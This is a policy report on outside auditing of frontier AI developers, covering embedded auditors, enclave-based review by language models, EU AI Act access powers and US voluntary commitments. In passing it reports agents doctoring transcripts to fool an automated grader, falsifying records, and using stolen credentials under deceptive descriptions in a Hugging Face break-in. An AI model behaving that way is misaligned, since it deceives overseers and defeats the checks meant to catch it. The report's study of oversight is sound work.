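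Companies also worry that embedded auditors could carry secrets to rivals, and it is reasonable to ask how secure an auditor's own systems are. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the laptops in the developer's building removes most of this risk, but auditors could still disclose what they remember.

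Information can also reach auditors without the developer's approval. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that OpenAI dismissed several researchers over the transfer of confidential information to METR's auditors. A company must be able to enforce confidentiality, and it will not invite back an auditor that takes leaked files. But dismissals give employees who think the official account is wrong a strong reason to stay quiet, and auditors most need to hear from those employees. A channel that management can't monitor, such as the private interviews METR asked for, would help if the contract protects those who use it.

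#### Arguments about independence

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to the company's power to choose what auditors can examine. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the auditors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine.

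OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Auditors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. The blogger thezvi thinks the auditors are well chosen and the investigations valuable, but that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. This assessment seems right, because the evidence the auditors will see goes well beyond a normal pre-release test, but "employee-like" is the wrong word for someone who may talk only to approved colleagues.

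Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier lab.

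Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on good relations with companies, and that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any auditor will feel the same pressure as long as access is voluntary.

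### A language model as the reader

Human readers remember confidential material and might disclose it, so the auditor-in-a-box proposal instead uses an open language model in an enclave that retains nothing it reads. The developer and the auditor first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the exact instructions to the model and the form of the answer. The enclave then runs only that plan and releases only an answer in the agreed form, which might be a single yes or no. A prototype has run example plans from start to finish in a real enclave.

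Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR have already studied confidential Claude usage data without an enclave, using a tool called Anthropic Insights to investigate their own research questions. Anthropic audited the data it shared with them for privacy and published aggregate results. The researchers had to trust Anthropic to run the tool honestly. An enclave would remove much of the need to trust Anthropic about the software it ran.

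The Hugging Face inquiry is the best available test of the reading itself, because AI agents did most of it and people then checked part of their work. Wijk and colleagues report many errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The team also couldn't rule out that its analysis agents had lied, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack.

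False alarms would cause trouble for a yes-or-no answer. The team searched all 1,300 or so transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human. The search returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real, so at least four were wrong. Suppose an enclave ran the same search on a similar set of transcripts in which no agent had ever considered it. If false alarms arose independently at that rate, the chance of at least one, and so of a wrong "yes", would be about

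$$1-\left(1-\frac{4}{1300}\right)^{1300} \approx 0.98.$$

The plan could instead require several flags before returning "yes", or have a second model check each flag, but then it might miss a single serious case.

Under the proposal, a developer that the model wrongly flags can appeal by submitting further evidence to the enclave, and has every reason to do so. The parties can therefore set the model to flag too much instead of too little. There is no such remedy for a miss, because the developer won't appeal a clean result and the auditor can't see what the model overlooked. In the inquiry, an early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, and an enclave with a fixed plan would have certified that result. The team found the transcripts through follow-up analysis and then wrote a new search aimed at them. Even that search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that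 had started the message board.

Attestation also does not show whether the files are complete. On the second visit to OpenAI, an enclave would have processed 285 transcripts correctly and produced a signed result based on about 30% of the activity. The plan could include the test with 100 random messages, or the enclave could query the developer's systems directly instead of relying on files the developer submits. Someone would still have to confirm that those are the systems the company really uses.

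A language model reviewing transcripts in an enclave would be an automated grader, and the agents that produced the transcripts might try to mislead it, as might the developer. At OpenAI, agents had tried to doctor their transcripts to fool an automated grader that OpenAI wasn't actually using.

The idea works better for narrow questions that an auditor needs to ask repeatedly. One good candidate is whether training has penalised a model's written reasoning, since Anthropic's first answer to METR about this proved unreliable. An embedded auditor could learn where the relevant settings are stored, agree on a precise definition of "penalised", and leave behind a check that reports yes or no each week. The auditor would have to return occasionally to see whether the check still covered the systems in use and to look for questions nobody had thought to ask.

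## What laws and voluntary commitments require

METR and Apollo Research gained access to Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to provide access to a model and to fine one that refuses. Most other commitments to outside testing are voluntary, including the EU's Code of Practice and the accord that six American companies signed at the White House.

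### Law in force: the Commission's power to demand access

The power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later to give developers time to adapt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any developer with a turnover above €500 million.

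Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

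The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which cover model weights even though the article doesn't mention them. It came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. It can also set a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use. The access has to suit the purpose of the test, which gives a developer some grounds to argue that a request goes too far.

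The rules don't settle whether the Commission may take away a copy of the weights or must examine them on the developer's machines. Each decision must specify the technical means, so this could differ from case to case.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require. This would protect secret test questions that an ordinary API exposes. But the RUSI taskforce recommends session logs as a control, and without them an intruder using a stolen login is harder to notice. The Commission would also have to trust the developer that the logs were off, unless the model ran in an enclave whose software the Commission had checked.

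Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person or organisation "has in place or has access to" information security protocols. A smaller auditor, such as a university group, could presumably meet this requirement by working in somebody else's secure facility. Independence may be harder to show, because the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the auditors who know frontier models best tend to have such contracts. The Commission can still appoint an expert who has had these contracts. A developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

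If a case may lead to a fine, the developer has a right to see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. The European Commission therefore normally shows the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, either electronically or at its own premises. The developer gets redacted versions of the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings. This arrangement resembles the clean teams that Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, except that it is legally binding.

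The European Commission doesn't seem eager to use its strongest powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. It may also lack the staff to use them. In July 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warned that under ordinary government hiring practices, much of the best talent would go to places like the UK AI Security Institute.

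### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code, which is voluntary to sign, or by other means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to a small number of developers.

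That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has separate rules for outside testing before and after a model's release:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified independent auditors | An "adequate number" of independent auditors, chosen by published criteria |
| Model access | As appropriate, activations, gradients, raw output scores and written reasoning; the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where available |
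| Information | As appropriate, the standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and past test results | Not specified |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | Not specified |
| The auditor's test data | The developer may not store or analyse it without permission | The developer may use results only to assess and reduce risk, and may not train on the data without permission |

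Auditors can cite the entry for past test results when they ask to see unpublished evaluations, although the developer can argue that a particular result isn't relevant.

Before releasing a model, developers must also send the AI Office a report containing all the test results that help explain the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report also describes what access outside auditors had, or the auditors can tell the office directly. The office can then check whether an auditor had enough access to support its conclusions. The public gets at most a summary, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive material from it.

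After release, developers must not retaliate against auditors who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. They also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. Anthropic gives its first-tier auditors less protection, since they need its permission to publish.

#### When a developer can skip outside tests

A developer doesn't need outside tests for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must raise no materially different risks. The developer makes this comparison itself and justifies it to the AI Office.

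The other exemption applies before release, when a developer has looked for qualified auditors but failed to appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the auditors it has identified. If it still appoints nobody, it can release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

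Some exemption of this kind is reasonable, because otherwise a shortage of auditors could block every release. But the definition of "qualified" is open to abuse. It requires relevant expertise, "appropriate" information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. A developer could demand a level of security that hardly any auditor can provide and then report, truthfully, that it found no qualified auditor. The AI Office would have to judge whether the demand was genuine.

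#### Security conditions

Until a developer publishes or deletes a model's weights, it must encrypt them, limit who can reach them, and secure any interface with access to them, for instance by capping its output. Its defences must be designed to stop insiders, as well as outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of €1 million. Employees and contractors who might read or alter unreleased weights need background checks, and the auditors' right to access doesn't override that rule. A developer that can't use one of the listed measures can use another that achieves the same aim.

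Samwald and colleagues include enclaves among these measures, "as appropriate", to protect weights while a model is running. They don't ask for an enclave to protect the auditor's questions, whose secrecy depends on the developer keeping its promise not to store them. A developer could therefore follow the Code closely and still offer no technical protection for a secret test.

### Why "appropriate" remains disputed

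The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" loosely. A measure has to be suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and it may reflect best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues think their access level AL1 corresponds to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, though they expect that these standards may change.

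If they are right, a developer that only lets auditors send prompts and one that lets them inspect its model's activations could both claim to give appropriate access. The glossary also defines best practice as whatever developers accept as the best current method. Developers could therefore keep the minimum standard from rising by not offering more access.

Other parts of the Code support a stricter reading. According to its introduction, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under Charnock and colleagues' mapping, AL2 would then be the usual minimum for a risky model. Testers must also be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and the Code suggests fine-tuning as one way to do this. In the unlearning experiments, fine-tuning recovered knowledge that prompts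 could not, so an auditor restricted to prompts would struggle to meet this standard.

The stricter reading seems better, but it is open to challenge. The mapping is Charnock and colleagues' own and has no official status, and the list of internal signals that auditors may need is qualified by "as appropriate". Developers also have reasons to resist this reading. One industry submission on a draft of the Code objected that "non-restrictive" access for outside auditors went far beyond existing practice, in which developers admit selected assessors under strict conditions. The final text calls for "adequate" access, which doesn't resolve the disagreement. The AI Office will probably have to resolve it in its dialogues with developers, and outsiders may not learn what it decided.

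### Promises, bills and state law in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

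The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is an audit of the company's procedures, which an auditor could arguably complete by reading documents and interviewing staff, without running a model. The clause doesn't mention weights, unpublished results, a minimum time or security conditions.

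The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. On the day of the signing, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quoted him as saying the companies would be "policing each other". The accord sets no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

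After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract.

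The accord also lets the companies decide how independent their auditors must be. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded auditor and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that auditors should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. The EU Code requires auditors to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Accenture might meet even that requirement, since it is large enough not to depend on one client, but a small firm with one big customer would not.

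Congress could turn such promises into law, as the accord itself notes. Goyal and colleagues mention federal proposals to make audits of frontier developers mandatory. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in July 2026, is only a bill, and the leaked Anthropic text is only a company draft, so neither currently requires developers to give anyone access to their models or evaluation results.

California's SB 53, which is in force, mainly requires frontier developers to disclose information. They must describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. They must also report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues say the law defines narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside a test. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, didn't trigger mandatory reporting. New York City requires outside audits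 for bias in automated hiring tools.

### A standard and a British plan

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from auditors (Stosz and colleagues), sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but object that neither AEF-1 nor the EU Code specifies when an auditor needs a particular kind of access.

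"Sufficient" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", but it ties access to the claim being tested, so an auditor can use evidence to argue for the access it needs. For example, if a developer claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, the auditor can cite the unlearning experiments and ask to fine-tune the model. If the developer says no, which a standard can't prevent, the auditor can decline to certify the claim because it couldn't check it.

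The British government's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, from September 2025, is a plan to build up an auditing industry. It treats limited access to information as an obstacle and proposes that a consortium work out what information auditors need, but it doesn't oblige developers to provide any.

### Remote access and who pays for it

None of the laws in force or voluntary commitments described here creates a general duty to provide remote access. The closest is the Commission's power to demand it for a particular test.

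| Text | Status in December 2026 | Remote access | Cost of secure access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92, and the 2026 rules | Law in force | The Commission can demand it case by case | The developer must provide access; no rule on funding an expert's secure facility |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | One permitted option | Free access after release; "adequate" resources before it |
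| White House accord | Promise | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force | Not required | Not covered |
| UK roadmap | Government plan | Not required | An £11 million fund for new auditing methods, not for secure facilities as such |

For testing after release, a developer that has signed the EU Code can choose between providing an API, giving access at its premises, supplying hardware, and publishing the weights. The Code mentions "transport" beside on-site access, which suggests that the developer should also cover the auditor's travel. An auditor can't insist on working from home or on keeping its questions off the developer's machines.

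The Code goes further on cost than the other texts. It entitles auditors to adequate resources before a model's release, including computing time and engineering support. This could be read as covering the cost of running an enclave, although the Code doesn't state this. The entitlement doesn't cover the auditor's own security, such as vetted staff and protected computers, which an auditor must have to count as qualified. Small developers that struggle with these rules can ask the AI Office for support or resources, but the Code has no such provision for small auditors.

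## Who gets secure access and who does not

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students want to test a developer's claim that training has removed dangerous biology knowledge from an unreleased model. They need to fine-tune the model, and the developer is willing in principle to let them. It sends them a non-disclosure agreement, which the university's lawyers take two months to negotiate. It then asks for a locked room, dedicated computers, background checks on all three, and an outside assessment of the university's network. One of the students is a foreign citizen whose check takes longer than the others', and the developer releases the model before that check is finished.

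Each demand in this invented case is reasonable, since it addresses a risk that the RUSI taskforce also took seriously. Real researchers have met the same obstacles. Beers and Toner write that outside studies of AI systems typically need lengthy legal agreements, a secure physical facility, tight limits on the questions researchers may ask, or some combination of these. Hurel and colleagues quote the British government's 2025 roadmap, which says that AI labs have no established practices for giving auditors information. Each newcomer therefore has to negotiate access from scratch.

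Auditors that developers already know have a large advantage. Outsiders need a track record before they are trusted with access, but they cannot build one without access.

### What it costs, and who has the money

Computing for a simple test is cheap. The double-blind test of Gemini ran on a single H100 chip, which cloud companies usually rent for a few dollars an hour. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would cost $40, plus a little for the questions.

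Reviewing a developer's internal records costs far more. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry averaged 2 million tokens each, having a model read them once at that price would cost

$$\frac{1{,}300 \times 2{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}\times \$8 = \$20{,}800.$$

An investigation needs many passes over the same material, and the agents' written analysis adds to the cost. METR did that work with free access to OpenAI's models. A university group would need similar free access from the company it was investigating, or a large grant.

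Secure premises, staff screening and security assessments are harder to price, because few auditors or developers publish what they spend on them. Their effect on small groups is easier to see. If $F$ is the yearly cost of staying secure, $n$ is the number of audits in a year and $v$ is the extra cost of each audit, then

$$\text{cost per audit} = \frac{F}{n} + v.$$

In a hypothetical case with modest figures, security costs an audit group $500,000 a year and each audit adds $50,000. A group that audits one model a year pays $550,000 per audit, while a group that audits ten pays $100,000 per audit. The smaller group could be just as good at testing models and still be unable to compete.

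METR can afford these fixed costs better than most. It had roughly $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in 2024, but its annual budget may not have risen fivefold because commitments can cover several years of spending. The 2026 commitments are several times the size of the British government's whole fund for new auditing methods.

Like money, skilled staff and computing power are scarce. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. Those figures describe AI research as a whole, but auditors recruit from the same graduates and rent the same chips.

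An auditor depends on donors if it refuses developers' money, as METR does, and otherwise on its clients. Beers and Toner suggest that enclaves could support another business model, in which a private auditor treats its test questions as intellectual property. At present a developer could keep the questions after the first test. If an enclave kept them secret, a small firm with one very good test could sell it to every developer. This model would do little for a university group, which normally has to publish its methods.

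### What researchers reported in 2023–2025

Most of the research on who gets access predates the arrangements of 2026. For their 2023 study of structured access, Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers about what they would need from a developer's interface. They found little clarity about which functions would help most, which may be one reason developers didn't build more of them. Interviews about needs can't show how many people asked for access and were refused.

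*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) looked at company policies. Developers' terms of service banned much of what a safety tester does, such as trying to get harmful answers out of a model. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued for testing in good faith. A few companies ran access programmes for researchers but chose the participants themselves. Hurel and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that companies varied widely, with some giving outsiders almost no access to non-public models.

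A year later, little had improved. Klyman and colleagues concluded in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford policy brief from February 2025, that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

Both works are now partly out of date. Developers that sign the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against auditors who follow certain rules when testing released models. Security teams and life scientists can also apply to use capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. For example, Anthropic gives vetted organisations Mythos 5.2, a version of its strongest public model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology work.

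Such a programme is a poor substitute for an audit because it admits people to use the model in their own work and doesn't offer them internal signals or unpublished test results. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some customers have an exemption, and the company plans a version in which the data stays on the customer's systems. An auditor with a secret test would need the exemption or that version.

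The gap between the auditors with the most access and everyone else has probably grown since these studies. In 2024, outsiders could usually expect at most early use of a model and a little documentation. Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, while a doctoral student with no contacts there still starts with a customer account.

### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

The UK AI Security Institute has the money, secure premises and vetted staff that most auditors lack. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Three months later,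 the institute was left out of early access.

Access restrictions affected customers before auditors. Anthropic had planned to extend its Glasswing programme, which gives defenders early use of Mythos models, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. But in June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that shut out foreign nationals, including those who worked for American AI companies. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, officials acted after a way around the models' safeguards was discovered.

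The government then made an exception for foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic or an approved organisation, allowing them to use Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. The controls ended on 30 June. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of US organisations, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

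Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of US organisations and working with the US government to widen access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

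Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model when it was released, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic reported that METR, which is based in California, carried out external testing for the 5.1 release.

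The reason isn't confirmed. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic was acting at Washington's request, but the source who described their suspicion offered no proof, and Anthropic declined to comment.

What happened to later models is even less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released two days earlier. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately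 replied to reporters.

Three anonymous sources, two of them officials, support the claim that the request was made, but they don't establish that either company complied with it for those models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says that Anthropic appears to have followed the request, but its only example is Mythos 5.1, which came out more than three weeks before the report.

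The US official said that reviewing models first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release that same month. Both can be true only if US testers had already finished testing Astra, or if the policy was looser than the official suggested. The reported request was for the British to wait, which is milder than a ban, but waiting can still exclude them from pre-release testing if the developer releases the model in the meantime.

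The institute had access again by November. It tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 before their release, as did METR and a group called Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It isn't clear why Anthropic could share this model but not the previous one.

Remote access technology would not have solved the institute's problem in September. An enclave addresses a developer's worry that its weights will leak, but the American official's stated concern was to secure US systems before foreign partners got access to a model that might be able to attack them. An enclave that released only scores might meet that concern too, because test scores can't be used to attack those systems. But the US government would have to accept that argument, and the institute would have to give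 up most of the hands-on testing that makes its work valuable.

The institute tests models by voluntary agreement, but a legal right to access might not have helped either. The European Commission can order a developer to give access, but the AI Act covers models offered in the EU, and Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. If a model were offered in the EU and also under US export controls, its developer could face contradictory orders from the Commission and the US government.

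### Whether a few trusted auditors are enough

It is reasonable to admit only a few auditors. Each additional person with deep access is another possible source of a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA. Today's models are also more dangerous than LLaMA was, so the public too has reason to want few people to have access to versions without safeguards.

Audits also take up the time of the developer's lawyers and engineers, who can review only so many contracts and so much code before a release. Three thorough audits may well be more useful than thirty that go no further than black-box testing.

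The opposing argument is that a small group of auditors asks a narrow range of questions. Hatheway points out that the US government's testing centre, CAISI, mostly looks at national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and pays less attention to data privacy and the reliability of information. She also argues that academics who rely on companies for computing power end up choosing questions that suit those companies. She gives no example of researchers dropping or softening a study for this reason, but METR's staff have admitted that wanting to be invited back influenced some of their judgement calls.

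The Singapore institute's test of Gemini for locally harmful content is a small example of what a narrow circle of auditors would miss. An American or British auditor would be unlikely to write that test and might not recognise a bad answer.

Auditors' dependence on developers is a separate problem from how few auditors have access. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, so Hatheway doubts its independence. A developer can drop an auditor it finds troublesome, and with so few qualified for the deepest access, a lost one would be hard to replace. What happened to the UK institute in September shows that a government can also cause such a loss, even when no one has complained about the auditor's work.

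Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, quoted by Hurel and colleagues, warn that careless release can increase risk and that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". These concerns conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about who can access the model and the second is about who chooses the tests, and these can be different people. A trusted body with deep access could run tests written by universities, charities and foreign institutes, and report back to them. It would have to publish how it chose between proposals, or it would become a new gatekeeper.

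### Remedies and the barriers they leave

Each proposal for widening access addresses some of the barriers. The entries in this table are judgements about how each proposal would work for an auditor of a closed model.

| Remedy | Secure premises | Cost | Developer's refusal | Legal risk | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted environment | Mostly removed | Reduced | Remains | Remains | Remains |
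| Shared public facility | Removed | Greatly reduced | Remains | Reduced | Depends on the host country |
| Legal protection for good-faith research | Remains | Remains | Remains | Mostly removed | Remains |
| Open-weight model as a stand-in | Removed | Reduced | Avoided | Mostly avoided | Mostly avoided |
| Right of access for vetted researchers | Reduced | Remains | Mostly removed | Reduced | Depends on the law |

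**Hosted environments.** In the design that Trask and colleagues tested, each party controls the enclave from an ordinary Python notebook in a web browser, so the auditor needs little more than a laptop. The auditor never holds the weights and so doesn't need a secure place to store them. Hosting the audit this way is the most direct answer to the demand for secure premises, and developers that offer it should relax that demand. Some checks on people and devices would remain, because a laptop can still be stolen or hacked.

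A hosted environment makes access easier to grant, which leaves a reluctant developer with fewer excuses, but the developer can still refuse. Beers and Toner stress that, in every use of OpenMined's software up to the time they wrote, the company that owned the system had the right to reject any question.

Several groups could share a secure public facility, with one security team and one set of legal templates. In the invented example above, ten groups that each did one audit a year would pay $100,000 each instead of $550,000. Hatheway proposes a network of institutes at universities or non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. The money exists in principle, since the British government is putting £1.1 billion into an AI hardware plan, according to Hansard, and a small part of that would buy a lot of secure computing for auditors.

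The joint analysis of official statistics offers a partial model. Beers and Toner report that OpenMined has helped the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly while keeping it private. Those agencies were willing partners, though, and a public facility would still have to persuade developers to send it their models. A building that held several companies' weights would also be a very attractive target. Leaving each model on the developer's machines would be safer, with the facility supplying the vetted staff, secure terminals and contracts. The facility's host government would presumably decide which nationalities to admit.

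Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test their models in good faith. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more day to day, because an automated filter can close an account long before a developer considers legal action. Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, so the protection needs rules of conduct, such as reporting serious flaws privately first, and someone other than the developer to decide borderline cases.

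This would help the many researchers who work through ordinary accounts, but it wouldn't give anybody activations, test reports or computing time. Beers and Toner therefore want a second kind of law, to support important projects that a company would rather decline. They point to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would make social media companies give researchers access to internal information for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

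A researcher who can't get access to a closed model can download an open-weight one and test it without anyone else seeing their questions. Large open models need powerful hardware, though. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion parameters, so even at one byte each, its weights alone need ten H100 chips. Many universities can afford to rent those for a few days, and the others can use an academic host such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, if it offers the model they need.

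The drawback of testing an open model as a stand-in is that the results are about a different model. Attacks found on open models often work on closed ones, so stand-ins are useful for discovering problems, but they are much less useful for checking a particular claim. If a developer claims that its new model won't help with a biological weapon, testing GLM-5.1 can show that the auditor's method works, but the auditor still needs access to the developer's model to check the claim.

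Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right of access to data from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator rather than to the company. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, show that the data are necessary, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data.

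The platform can object within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It then has to suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The requirement to suggest an alternative is the most valuable part of the scheme for auditors, because a developer that called everything a trade secret would have to propose something else, such as an enclave, instead of refusing.

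The scheme's detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, and it covers research into systemic risks from platforms, such as the spread of illegal content. The Commission showed that it will enforce researchers' rights when it fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing their access to data. However, that case concerned a related rule on publicly visible data, so it provides little evidence of how companies will respond when vetted researchers request confidential data.

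The scheme would need substantive changes to work for AI models. Platform researchers mostly receive records, whereas an auditor may need to fine-tune a model or read its activations, and someone has to pay for the computing power. The requirement to belong to a research organisation would exclude commercial auditors and people working alone. Applicants must also show that they can protect the data, the same condition that stopped the professor and the two students. The detailed rules allow access through secure environments, so a regulator could let applicants meet this condition by working in an environment run by someone else.
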